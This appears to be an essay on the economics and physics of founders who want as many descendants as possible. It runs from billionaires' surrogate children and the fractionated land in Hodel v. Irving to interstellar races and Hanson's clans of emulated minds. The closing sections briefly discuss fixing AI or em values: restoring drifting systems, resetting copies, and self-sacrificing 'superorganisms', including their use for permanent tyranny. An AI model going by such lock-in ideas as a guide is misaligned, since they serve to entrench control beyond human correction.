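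Shigeta won custody of 13 surrogate children in February 2018. The court found that he was their biological father, could raise them and had no connection with human trafficking, according to the Bangkok Post's *Rich Japanese man wins custody of 13 surrogate children*. The surrogates had given up their rights, so the court made him the sole parent. AsiaNews' *Surrogacy, Japanese man given 'lone custody' of 13 children* quotes the court as citing the "happiness and opportunities" he could offer. It also reports that he had declared he always wanted a large family to inherit his fortune. He didn't attend the trial, and a press report on the Center for Genetics and Society website says only that he "reportedly" wanted this.

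A judge in Los Angeles refused a similar request from Xu Bo, founder of the Chinese games company Duoyi Network, who is worth about $1.1 billion according to Fortune (2025). Xu had applied for parental rights to at least four unborn children. Court staff noticed his name recurring and found at least eight more children, born or on the way.

*The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the confidential hearing in the summer of 2023, based on accounts from people who attended. Xu appeared by video from China and told the judge, Amy Pellman, that he hoped for about 20 American-born children, all boys, who would one day take over his business. Nannies in California were already raising several of them, and he had not yet met them because he had been busy with work. Pellman refused to recognise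 him as the parent, although American courts normally grant such recognition quickly in surrogacy cases.

Much about Xu is unconfirmed. His company claimed on social media that he had more than 100 children born through surrogacy in America. A former partner has alleged that the number could be 300 (Ngo, 2025, *Chinese gaming billionaire reportedly fathers 100-plus surrogate children*). The company told the Journal that much of the newspaper's account was untrue but didn't explain which parts. It later accused the newspaper of fabricating information, according to the campaign group Texas Right to Life.

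Xu has also spoken of wanting "50 high-quality sons" and has claimed that "having more children can solve all problems", according to Benzinga's *Chinese Billionaire Who Fathered 100 Children Eyes US-Born Heirs For Business Succession* (2025). But if the aim is a capable successor, each additional son soon adds little. Suppose each son has a one in ten chance of being able to run the company. With 20 sons, the chance that at least one can is 88%. With 50 it is 99.5%, and another 50 add only about half a percentage point, so someone who wanted sons only for this reason would stop long before the money ran out.

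### Pavel Durov's will

Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging app Telegram, is the official father of six children with three partners. Most of his other children come from sperm donations. In a 2024 post quoted by ITC.ua, he wrote that a friend who couldn't have children had asked him to donate about 15 years earlier. The head of the clinic then told him that good donor material was scarce and that he had a "civic duty" to donate anonymously to help other couples. This "sounded crazy enough" for him to sign up. The clinic has since told him that his donations led to more than 100 babies in 12 countries.

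In June 2025 Durov told the French magazine *Le Point* that he had written a will treating all his children alike. "They are all my children and will all have the same rights!" he said, as translated in the BBC's *Telegram boss to leave fortune to over 100 children he has fathered*. They will wait 30 years for the money, because he wants them "to live like normal people" and not to depend on a bank account.

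The BBC put his fortune at $13.9 billion, and Fortune (2025) estimated that each child could inherit about $132 million.

The number of heirs may still be rising. A Moscow clinic called AltraVita has advertised his frozen sperm, and he pays for the fertility treatment of women under 37 who use it, according to Newser's *Billionaire With 100 Kids Pays Women to Use His Sperm*. The Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported that the clinic was still offering the free treatment on 30 July 2026. If $13.9 billion is split equally among 100 children, each gets $139 million, and one more child would reduce each share by about $1.4 million, or 1%.

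Whether the children will get anything depends on Durov's decisions and on the courts. A lawyer told Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) that under Russian law a sperm donor isn't the legal father unless he chooses to recognise a particular child, and that a court wouldn't order a genetic test at the mother's request. On the day of Lenta.ru's report, Russia's financial monitoring agency put Durov on its list of terrorists and extremists. The lawyer added that if the state confiscated his property, heirs could claim only what was left.

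### Elon Musk's reason

Elon Musk has 14 known children, by Long and colleagues' count. Fortune's 2025 profile of Durov calls both men pro-natalists, people who want others to have more children too. Musk explained on Twitter in July 2022 that he was doing his "best to help the underpopulation crisis" and that a collapsing birth rate was by far the biggest danger to civilisation.

Taken at face value, this is a reason to want more people, whoever their parents are, rather than a wish to extend one's own line. Fourteen children make no measurable difference to a world with more than 130 million births a year, and Musk could add far more people by paying for other families' children. The reason may still be sincere, since someone may set an example as well as spend money.

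Durov's account of his donations isn't about continuing his line either, and Xu's and Shigeta's reported reasons concern heirs. None of the four has said publicly that he wants as many descendants as possible for its own sake. The closest evidence of such a wish is secondhand. Nathan Zhang, who runs a network of fertility clinics for wealthy Chinese clients, told Long and colleagues that some clients commission dozens or even hundreds of babies to found "an unstoppable family dynasty".

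### Dividing by a hundred, again and again

In the first generation, having many children barely conflicts with providing for them. If $5 million is enough for a comfortable life, Durov could give that much to each of 2,780 children from his fortune. Providing for all his descendants becomes harder once those children have children of their own.

The table shows $13.9 billion divided equally among each generation of descendants, starting with the founder's 100 children. Every descendant also has 100 children in the second and third columns, but two in the last.

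| Generation | 100 children each, no growth | 100 children each, 5% real growth a year | Two children each after the first generation, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $139 million | $139 million | $139 million |
| 2 | $1.39 million | $4.7 million | $70 million |
| 3 | $13,900 | $159,000 | $35 million |
| 4 | $139 | $5,400 | $17 million |
| 5 | $1.39 | $183 | $9 million |

The growth column assumes 25 years between generations and no spending. Even so, a great-grandchild's share would buy a modest house in a cheap town, and each heir in the next generation would inherit about the price of a used car. The fifth generation would number ten billion, more than the world's present population. The pattern can't continue that far, because descendants would have to marry one another well before then.

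To keep each share constant, the fortune has to multiply by the number of children in every generation. With n children and 25 years between generations, it must grow by n^(1/25) − 1 a year in real terms.

| Children per parent | Real growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 20.2% |

A careful family might sustain annual growth of 2.8%, after spending and taxes, for a long time, but it couldn't sustain 20.2%. A $13.9 billion fortune growing at that rate would reach $1.39 trillion in 25 years and $139 trillion in 50, more than the world now produces in a year.

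These rates assume that each heir marries someone with no money. If everyone has two children and marries someone equally rich, each couple passes two inheritances to two children, so the shares hold steady without growth. Marriage helps much less with a hundred children. Even if every mother brought an equal fortune, the family's wealth would still have to grow about 17% a year.

How many children the founder has matters less than how many his descendants have. A man with 100 children whose descendants have two each can leave his great-great-great-grandchildren rich. A founder who wants each descendant to have 100 children too must accept that within a century they will inherit almost nothing from him. He could avoid dividing the fortune by leaving it to a single heir or a trust, but it would still have to support the same number of people.

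### Forty acres and 439 owners

Land on American Indian reservations went through something like this for about a century, because federal law required it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor traced the problem to laws of the late nineteenth century that broke up land held in common by tribes. Congress wanted to open land to white settlers and push Indians to assimilate. The 1889 law for the Sioux gave each male head of a household 320 acres and most other people 160.

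The United States held the allotted land in trust for its owners to stop settlers from getting it cheaply. The owners therefore often could not sell it or split it into separate plots. When an owner died, each heir inherited a fraction of the whole tract, and each heir's own heirs inherited fractions of that fraction. Before 1910, owners could not leave the land to one person by will.

Tract 1305, on a Sioux reservation, was among the worst results. These are the figures O'Connor gave for it:

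| Tract 1305 | |
|---|---|
| Size | 40 acres |
| Estimated value | $8,000 |
| Owners | 439 |
| Total rent a year | $1,080 |
| Largest owner's rent a year | $82.85 |
| Owners who get less than $1 a year | two thirds |
| Owners who get less than 5 cents a year | one third |
| Smallest owner's rent | 1 cent every 177 years |
| Cost of administration a year | $17,560 |

The government spent about sixteen times as much managing the tract as the tract earned. Officials needed a common denominator of 3,394,923,840,000 to write every owner's share as a fraction of the whole.

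Property can pass from one owner to 439 in four generations of ordinary families, with four or five heirs to each owner. If each owner had 100 children, two generations would be enough.

Congress stopped allotting land in 1934, but existing shares kept splitting. In 1983 it passed the Indian Land Consolidation Act. Under section 207, when an owner died, any share that was 2% or less of a tract and had earned the owner under $100 in the previous year went to the tribe, and the heirs got no compensation. Relatives of four deceased members of the Oglala Sioux Tribe sued. The four had owned 41 such shares between them, and one estate had lost only two, worth about $100 together.

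All nine justices agreed in 1987 that Congress had gone too far. O'Connor accepted that the splitting was a serious problem and that tribe members would benefit from putting the land back together. But section 207 stopped the shares from passing at death either by will or by ordinary inheritance, even when the heir already owned part of the same tract and would have ended up with a bigger piece. She thought Congress could lawfully forbid owners to divide such shares any further, or make them name an heir in a will. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Byron White, reached the same result for a different reason, that Congress had given owners no reasonable chance to combine their shares first.

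Congress had already softened the law by then. According to The Spokesman-Review, the new version let an owner leave a tiny share to someone who already owned part of the tract, and its limits depended on whether the land could earn $100 in any of the next five years. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that down too, in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), because land that earns very little rent may still be worth a good deal.

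Tract 1305 is evidence about what equal division does to property that people can't easily split or sell, though not about dynastic wishes, since its owners didn't choose the division. Money is much easier to divide, and an heir can spend even a few dollars. But Durov's fortune is mostly one company, Telegram, and he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Pavel Durov* that he had never sold a share of it. A hundred heirs with 1% each would have to agree on how to run it, or sell it.

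### What keeps such families rare

Only a handful of the world's more than 3,000 billionaires are reported to have dozens of children. There are probably others, since American surrogacy cases are usually private. One agency owner in California told Long and colleagues that he had helped fill a client's order for 100 children, spread over several agencies. A lawyer in Los Angeles described a billionaire who had 20. Even so, nothing suggests that large families are common among people who could afford them.

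Cost can't be the reason. Long and colleagues report that surrogacy costs foreign clients up to $200,000 per child. Raising a child in America costs an estimated $310,000 more. A hundred children would therefore cost up to about $51 million, less than 5% of Xu's reported fortune.

Each child also needs a woman willing to carry it. A man who hires surrogates needs nearly a hundred pregnancies to have a hundred children. Donating sperm is easier, because the women want the children for themselves and raise them. This is how Durov could have more than 100 children while, as he puts it, he prefers to live alone. The number of women who choose a donor limits how many children he can have.

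The law matters more for surrogacy, and it varies widely from place to place. China doesn't allow surrogacy. Shigeta's case helped bring about a Thai ban on commercial surrogacy for foreigners, according to the Associated Press' *Thai court gives Japanese man custody of surrogate kids* (2018). The United States has no federal rules, and states can set their own, as Riddle (2025) explained after a child welfare agency took 21 children from a couple near Los Angeles following an allegation of abuse. In November 2025 Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced a bill to stop people from China and some other countries from using American surrogates. A billionaire can still look for a country that permits what he wants, but a judge may have to approve the result, as Xu's hearing showed.

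Time is the hardest limit to overcome with money. A father who spends 40 hours a week with his children can give each of 100 children 24 minutes a week. Nannies can replace his labour but not his company, so this limit matters only if he wants to know his children. Zhang once asked a businessman who wanted more than 200 children at once how he planned to raise them all. The man had no answer, and Zhang turned him away.

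## One family's growth against the number of reachable stars

A family in which everyone has a hundred children outgrows the Earth within five generations. Space is the largest supply of resources any founder could hope to use. A more modest ambition, in which each descendant has only two children, is a fair test of whether even that supply would be enough.

### How much anyone can reach

Most of the universe is permanently out of reach. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so the gap between Earth and a distant galaxy keeps widening. Beyond a certain distance, even light leaving Earth now will never cross that gap. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are today. (A light year is the distance light travels in a year.) Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable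 universe, and others call it the reachable universe.

The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. It has between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The range is wide partly because galaxies vary enormously in size, and there may be many faint ones that astronomers haven't counted.

Those totals assume travel at the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million. Delay matters much less. About three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, pass out of reach every year, so a civilisation that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies. Ord concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it makes the ships even slightly faster or the departure slightly safer.

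Ord also assumes that dark energy, the unknown form of energy accelerating the universe's expansion, stays constant. If it doesn't, the expansion might stop accelerating, and travellers could then eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Even so, Ord suspects that most matter would decay before anyone reached it, and that other civilisations would claim some of the rest.

### Seventy-three doublings

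If a founder's line doubles every 25 years, its newest generation will have about 10^22 people after 73 doublings, or a little over 1,800 years. That is about one person for every reachable star, using the middle of Ord's range. A family that started growing at this rate in about AD 200 would be reaching that number now.

The result barely depends on how many stars there are. With 10^21 stars, the family has one member per star after about 1,740 years, and with 10^23, after about 1,910. Putting more people around each star doesn't help much either. Ten billion people per star, more than now live on Earth, would add 33 doublings, or about 830 years.

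At first the family can double each generation even if each couple has only two children, because every descendant marries an outsider. But after about 820 years it would be as large as the world's present population. Once no outsiders are left to marry, each couple needs four children to keep the family doubling.

Other families have claims too. If everyone alive today had an equal right to the reachable stars, each person would get more than a trillion. A family line that doubles every 25 years would use up that share in about 1,000 years.

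### The speed of light

The calculation so far assumes that every star is available from the start, but the family can use only the stars its ships have had time to reach. No ship can travel more than 1,800 light years in 1,800 years, and the Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light years across. Ord calculates that getting to half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, even at the speed of light.

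There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. After t years, ships that left Earth at the speed of light could have reached any star within t light years, a sphere that contains

(4/3) × π × t³ × 0.004 ≈ 0.017 t³ stars.

The newest generation of the family has 2^(t/25) members.

| Years since the founder | Newest generation | Stars within reach | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
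| 100 | 16 | 17,000 | 1,060 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 459,000 | 112 |
| 500 | 1.05 million | 2.1 million | 2 |
| 530 | 2.4 million | 2.5 million | 1 |
| 600 | 16.8 million | 3.7 million | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 trillion | 17 million | 0.000015 |

The family outnumbers the reachable stars after roughly 530 years. For the first century it would seem to be getting richer, because the number of reachable stars grows faster than the family. The family grows by 2.8% a year throughout, while the number of reachable stars grows by about 3/t in year t, which is 3% in year 100 but only 0.6% in year 500.

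Most of the assumptions favour the family. Its ships leave on the first day, travel at the speed of light and never stop to build anything. Stars are also assumed to be as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, but they thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way, and averaged over the whole reachable universe they are several million times sparser. If the ships travel at a tenth of light speed, the family outnumbers the stars it can reach after about 130 years, when it has only 40 members. One assumption works against the family, which is that each person needs a whole star. If a star can support ten billion people and the ships travel at light speed, the family outgrows the stars it can reach after about 1,470 years.

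With different numbers, the family would still outnumber the reachable stars, but at a different date. Whenever the elapsed time doubles, the number of reachable stars grows eightfold, while the size of the newest generation is squared. Between years 530 and 1,060, the number of reachable stars grows from about 2.5 million to 20 million, and the newest generation from 2.4 million to about 6 trillion.

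A family growing by 0.1% a year would also outnumber the stars within its reach, after about 26,500 years if stars were as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun. After t years, the number of stars within reach grows at a rate of 3/t, which eventually falls below any constant growth rate. The family would still outnumber the stars if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, because the region its ships had reached would grow more slowly than any exponential.

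### What has to change

A family that has outgrown its stars can slow its growth, accept less for each person, or take stars from others. The last two only delay the shortage. Halving every descendant's share or seizing all the stars of an equally large rival allows one more doubling, which takes 25 years. The family would have to double only about once every 400 million years on average to spread through half the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years, with one person per star at the end.

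Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), did a similar calculation for the world economy. At 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Karnofsky concludes that this growth must end in stagnation, collapse or a burst of much faster growth that reaches the limits sooner. A family line that doubles every 25 years would have one member per atom in the galaxy after about 5,800 years.

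Karnofsky wrote a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, to answer readers who objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more materials. The objection is weaker when the wish is for more descendants, because every additional descendant needs some matter and energy, whereas a new song can please people more than an old one without using more atoms.

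The argument rules out a family that keeps doubling forever, but not a founder's wish for as many descendants as possible. That wish could use every reachable star and still not be satisfied. It doesn't require rapid growth either, if the founder counts everyone who ever lives. If the family stayed at one person per star, or 10^22 people, and each lived for a century, it would have 10^32 members over a trillion years, and Ord notes that the smallest stars should burn for trillions of years.

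A founder whose descendants are computer programs might get still more of them by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy might run a trillion times as much computing as it does now. He treats this as an upper limit because hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures. Other researchers have questioned the idea.

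### The race for unclaimed stars

A family with no rivals would therefore have little reason to hurry. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what happens when there are rivals. In the model, colonies spread by launching seeds, which are spacecraft carrying whatever it takes to found a colony. Each colony grows and launches N seeds, and one in A survives the journey, so each colony founds N/A new ones on average. The first seed to land at a star keeps it, since Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce a claim to an unsettled star.

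At the edge of settlement, a family with N/A above 1 has, on average, more than one seed per colony survive to found another colony. Some of its members could send seeds farther, lose more of them, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until N/A falls to 1.

In an example with made-up numbers, two families each spend a century at every star, launch 1,000 seeds and fly at half the speed of light. The cautious family sends its seeds 10 light years, and one in a hundred survives. The bold family sends its seeds 15 light years, and one in a thousand survives.

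| | Cautious family | Bold family |
|---|---|---|
| New colonies per colony | 10 | 1 |
| Years per generation | 120 | 130 |
| Distance covered in 12,000 years | 1,000 light years | about 1,380 light years |

The cautious family has ten times as many surviving daughter colonies per generation, but the bold family is the first to reach every star beyond the cautious family's frontier.

Hanson's selection argument doesn't depend on most people being ambitious. If 999 of every thousand families are happy with the nearest stars, the descendants of the one that isn't will get almost all the distant stars. Christiano and Crawford disagreed about whether altruists or fanatics would win such a contest over the long run. In Hanson's model neither group has an inherent advantage, because speed determines the outcome.

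Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes life at the edge of settlement a million years from now. The settlers spend little on luxuries because they could use the same resources to grow or travel faster. They use up a star's resources without caring what happens to it after their seeds have left. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness, but a founder who wanted to provide for heirs as well as multiply them would not choose this future.

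Winning the race doesn't maximise the founder's descendants either. Resources burnt to gain speed can't support people later, so a family that had the same stars to itself could have far more members. The race also doesn't favour loyalty to the founder's wishes, because if one branch drops a tradition that uses up resources and travels faster as a result, it will take stars that a more faithful branch would have reached.

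Hanson's conclusions depend on many assumptions, including that by then technology has stopped improving and almost everyone has access to it, that no aliens are in the way, and that settlers vary in what they want and don't coordinate. He estimated at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions together will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

### Does living well slow settlers down?

One critic of Hanson imagined two civilisations that set out from neighbouring places at the same time. The first wants to fill the stars with people leading rich and happy lives, and the second wants only to spread. The critic argued that they would spread at almost the same speed, because the first could copy the second's strategy until the last reachable star was taken, and only then start living well.

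The settlers' machines would already have to carry enormous amounts of data for navigation and engineering, so adding an instruction to turn to good lives later might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, that would put them a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter much more. In an endless universe the slower settlers would still eventually lose the race, but the reachable universe is too small for that.

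Hanson accepted that this could work, but pointed out that it takes much foresight and self-control. Other readers worried that the settlers' goals might change during the journey, or that the machines might suffer. The critic had already addressed the first worry, arguing that digital instructions can carry error-correcting codes and so change far less than genes do.

The critic's argument implies that a family that wants to live well is at only a tiny disadvantage in Hanson's model if it delays its pleasures until the stars are taken. The argument doesn't help a family that wants to stop growing, because one that is content with three children and a single planet never joins the race. A founder's instructions about a name or a religion also put the family at only a tiny disadvantage, provided that nobody acts on them until the race is over.

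In a 2026 online exchange, two people disagreed about whether using more resources would win a family a larger share of the universe. One thought it wouldn't, because a family could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the speed of light using a tiny fraction of what it owned. The other replied that the energy needed rises without limit as a ship approaches light speed, so a family determined to arrive first would always have a reason to use more.

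Both points are physically correct. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram and enlarges the reachable volume by less than 3%. A traveller with no rivals gains little from the extra energy. But over a distance of a million light years, the faster ship arrives about 9,000 years before the slower one, early enough to claim every star they were both racing for.

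The second participant also suggested that families could spend more on the number of ships instead of their speed, and gave a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

galaxies, and B's result has the same form. Each does best, given what the other does, by spending 0.25, which is half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had a whole one.

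The waste grows with the number of rivals. If ten families each own a tenth of the first galaxy and compete for the second in the same way, each spends 90% of what it has.

However, the model assumes that a family's share depends on how much it spends relative to its rivals, at any level of spending. The two participants disagreed about this assumption. If a tiny outlay already buys nearly as many ships, at nearly as high a speed, as anyone can use, the race wastes very little. The first participant admitted to not having studied the question seriously. Without a better estimate of what ships and colonies would cost, nobody can say how much a contest between dynasties would waste.

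### Who could stop the race

Enforced property rights would remove the reason to race, because a family that knew in advance which stars it would own could travel as slowly as it liked. Hanson thinks there is limited time to arrange this. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overtake settlers who break the rules. Once its growth slows and the settlers are far enough away, threats from home no longer work.

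Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a bargain that could replace such threats. If most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good life, while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Contented families could make the same deal with a dynasty that wants as many descendants as possible, since they would lose almost nothing by giving up galaxies they had no use for. Two dynasties that both want everything are harder to satisfy, because every star that goes to one is lost to the other. They would still do better to divide the stars peacefully than to race for them, as long as each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

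In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, asks more generally whether competition will decide how the world develops. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, such as a universe dominated by agents that use all their resources to reproduce and claim more space. He names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage to defenders so great that each community can ignore its rivals.

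Assadi's argument gives a minimum probability that competition takes over. Suppose a world government has a 30% chance, strong coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance that none of the three occurs is then about 34%. Lowering it to about 5% would require a probability of about 63% for each. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and the calculation holds only if competition is certain to take over when none of the three occurs.

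Hanson's model already includes some of the defensive advantage that Assadi has in mind, since it assumes that defending a settled star takes far fewer resources than attacking it. A contented family could therefore keep its home, and its descendants might live there comfortably for billions of years. But it would own only a tiny part of the total, since even the entire Milky Way is just one of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

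Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which resembles a family that accepts less for each person. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so their communities grew larger and tended to win conflicts over territory. But early farmers were less well nourished and suffered more disease. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, though most people would probably not have chosen to switch.

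Many things in the modern world don't fit this pattern. Countries keep customs and laws that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and the very rich often have small families even though they could support larger ones. Assadi attributes this to technology changing too fast for selection to catch up. If technical progress eventually stopped, selection would have time to work again. He also thinks incomes might fall back towards subsistence if population kept growing after the economy had reached its limits.

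Selection could also favor patience, as Christiano argued. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the patient will be altruists, since self-interest or a mistaken ideology can also make someone patient. A patient founder who wants as many descendants as possible has a particular advantage, because having children both achieves that goal and spreads it.

These forces would have less effect if a family could fix its values permanently. Assadi suggests that advanced AI might allow this, because digital systems need not age or die, and their owners could restore an earlier version if a system's goals began to drift. A founder could use the same method to keep every branch of a family loyal, although rivals without such instructions might still be faster.

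## Robin Hanson's clans of copied minds

A founder's likeness fades down the generations because every child has a second parent. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of copied minds in which nobody needs a second parent. He explains the premise in the introduction. Engineers scan a human brain, record the features of its cells and how they connect, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model, which Hanson calls an em (short for emulation), would talk and work much as the original person did.

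An em is software, so it can make exact copies of itself. Each copy starts with the same memories, skills and personality, then changes as its experiences differ. All copies descended from one human form a clan.

### Why a thousand people could supply most of the population

Hanson expects most ems (software emulations of human brains) to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, because copying ends the shortage of excellent workers. Suppose it costs $1 to run an em for an hour of its own time, and in that hour Ann can check ten tax returns and Bob can check nine. Employers copy Ann until the price of a check falls to 10 cents, when her copies earn just enough to cover the cost of running them. Bob's copies would earn only 90 cents an hour, so nobody runs them. Ann's clan, made up of all her copies, therefore does all the tax checking even though she is only slightly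 better than Bob. If there were a trillion ems and a thousand clans, the average clan would have a billion members.

Wanting a large clan is therefore not enough to get one. A billionaire who is only as good at the job as Bob would have to pay for his copies himself. At a 5% return, $1 billion yields $50 million a year, enough to run about 5,700 copies at human speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so the same money could instead run 5.7 million copies at a thousandth of human speed, each of which would experience less than nine hours a year. Total experience is the same in both cases, so the founder has to decide whether to measure the clan by its number of copies or by its hours of experience.

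Copying stops relatedness from shrinking with each generation, but the copies still have to share the estate. Ann's copies need no inheritance, but they work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to live on. A founder of copies therefore faces the same choice as a father of a hundred children.

### Trust within the clan

Hanson expects ems to trust their clan more than any other group. A clan could advise each member from the experience of millions of nearly identical people. The law would hold the clan liable for what its members do, which would work like compulsory insurance. Anyone a member cheated could collect from the whole clan, so the clan would have a reason to police its members. It could also own large stakes in the firms where they work. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes on gwern.net, suggests that trade secrets would also lead clans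 to form institutions.

Hanson also sees limits to clan loyalty. He argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that industrial economies had to weaken family clans because people who favoured relatives were slow to change jobs and unfair to colleagues. Em firms would probably avoid relying on any one clan for the same reason. One reply is that an able clan needs few outsiders, because its copies can each learn a different trade. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, an em could finish what feels like a year of study in less than nine hours.

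Some steps in this forecast are much better supported than others:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Wages fall to about the cost of running an em | Supply and demand, if copying is cheap and nobody restricts it |
| A few clans do most of the work | The same reasoning, plus a guess about how far the best workers lead the next best |
| The economy doubles about every month | Fast copying, plus an extrapolation from three past eras of growth |
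| Clans are trusted and govern themselves well | A guess from how families and firms behave |
| Brain emulations take over human jobs before other software does | A guess |

Hanson calls many of his conclusions weak guesses. He defended the last one to Gizmodo by pointing out that employers still pay far more for human workers than for machines, despite centuries of automation. If he is wrong about it, a founder could still want copies, but the copies might not be able to earn a living. For example, ordinary software that checked eleven returns for a dollar would undercut Ann's clan, as Ann undercut Bob's.

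### A copy and a child

| | Child | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the founder | 1/2, then 1/4 for a grandchild | 1, however many times it is copied |
| Character at the start | A mixture of two families, with no memories | The founder's own, with the founder's memories |
| Time to produce | Nine months, then about twenty years of upbringing | As long as it takes to copy a file and find a computer |
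| Who shapes its values | Parents, friends and the child | The founder at first, then the copy's own experience |

Relatedness strictly applies to genes, but the same reasoning extends to copied minds, since a copy starts with every disposition the founder has. Hanson's remark that asexual beings have no reason to discount their descendants applies to ems too. Fortunes fade partly because spending habits correlate only weakly across generations, according to Overcoming Bias' *Future Wealth Inequity*, but a thrifty founder's copies would all start out thrifty.

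Clans of copies differ from human families most in how fast they can grow. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that the time it takes to raise people greatly limits economic growth today. A clan that began with one copy and doubled every month would outnumber the world's present population after 33 months, while a family that doubled every 25 years would need about 820 years. Physical limits would stop the clan's growth soon afterwards.

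In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that population changes that take centuries among humans could happen among digital minds within a fraction of a human lifetime. Wages might fall until they were enough to run a machine but not to support a person. If the state supported everyone who earned too little to live on, people could always create more claimants, so no budget would be large enough.

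Voting has the same problem, because anyone who can afford the hardware can create a majority. Hanson suggests weighting ems' votes by their speed. Under another proposal, each original person and all their copies would share one vote. Copying would no longer gain anyone extra votes, but a clan of a billion would have no more say than one human.

### More of oneself, more relatives, or neither?

A founder might see a copy as himself, as a relative, or as a useful worker, and his view would affect whether he could ever have enough copies.

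Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is Relation R, rather than being the same person. Relation R consists of the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later, including chains of overlapping links. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies, so that two people wake up with that person's memories. They can't both be the original, since they are two different people. But each has everything the original would have had by surviving in the ordinary way, and Parfit thought it absurd to treat this double success as a death.

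Philosophers are divided over a simpler case, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

If a founder wants copies in order to survive, and Parfit is right, one copy is enough and the others are backups. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in the next century, independently of the others. One copy gives the founder a 90% chance of surviving, three give 99.9%, and six give 99.9999%, so a few copies almost fully satisfy the wish. The wish has no limit only if the founder counts each copy's life as additional life for himself, like the person in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay who wants ever more blissful copies. Parfit's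 argument implies that two successors are no worse than one, but not that they are twice as good.

Survival through copies would also fade with time. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives 83 years in a month, and by then it may remember little of the founder's life. Parfit thought that weaker psychological links could justify less concern. So a kind of dilution returns even though relatedness stays at 1, unless the founder keeps making new copies from an old recording.

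If copies are relatives, the wish to provide for descendants is much harder to satisfy. By Rogers's reasoning, a founder would care about each copy as much as about himself, and about the thousandth as much as the first. The value he places on resources would then rise in proportion to their amount. Daly's public-good argument doesn't apply, because the founder shares these descendants with nobody.

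Identical twins are some evidence that people don't think of relatives in this way. They have a relatedness of 1, yet few seem to regard their twin's life as a continuation of their own or to want a thousand more twins, though nobody has ever had the option of getting more.

A founder who wants copies as workers, rather than for survival or as kin, needs only enough to run the firm or guard the estate. Once every post is filled, another copy adds little, unless he is in a rivalry where each side needs more staff whenever the other hires. Whether a billion nearly identical lives make the world better is a separate question from whether their founder would want them.

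### Keeping the copies loyal

The founders of foundations could not pass on their own values to the people they hired, but Shulman describes a method that might do so. An organisation saves a trusted em, tests copies of it thoroughly, and puts them to work. It deletes each copy after a short time, before experience can change its values, and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman points out that a government could use an entire police force staffed this way to protect a liberal constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny.

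Hanson uses the term "superorganism" for a group of ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups because they can copy a worker at its most productive moment for each short task and then delete the copy. Founders would also have reason to encourage this loyalty, since a founder who makes two copies and cares equally about both will want each to care about the other as much as about itself. Such loyalty would remove the conflict between founders and heirs that Galperti and Strulovici described.

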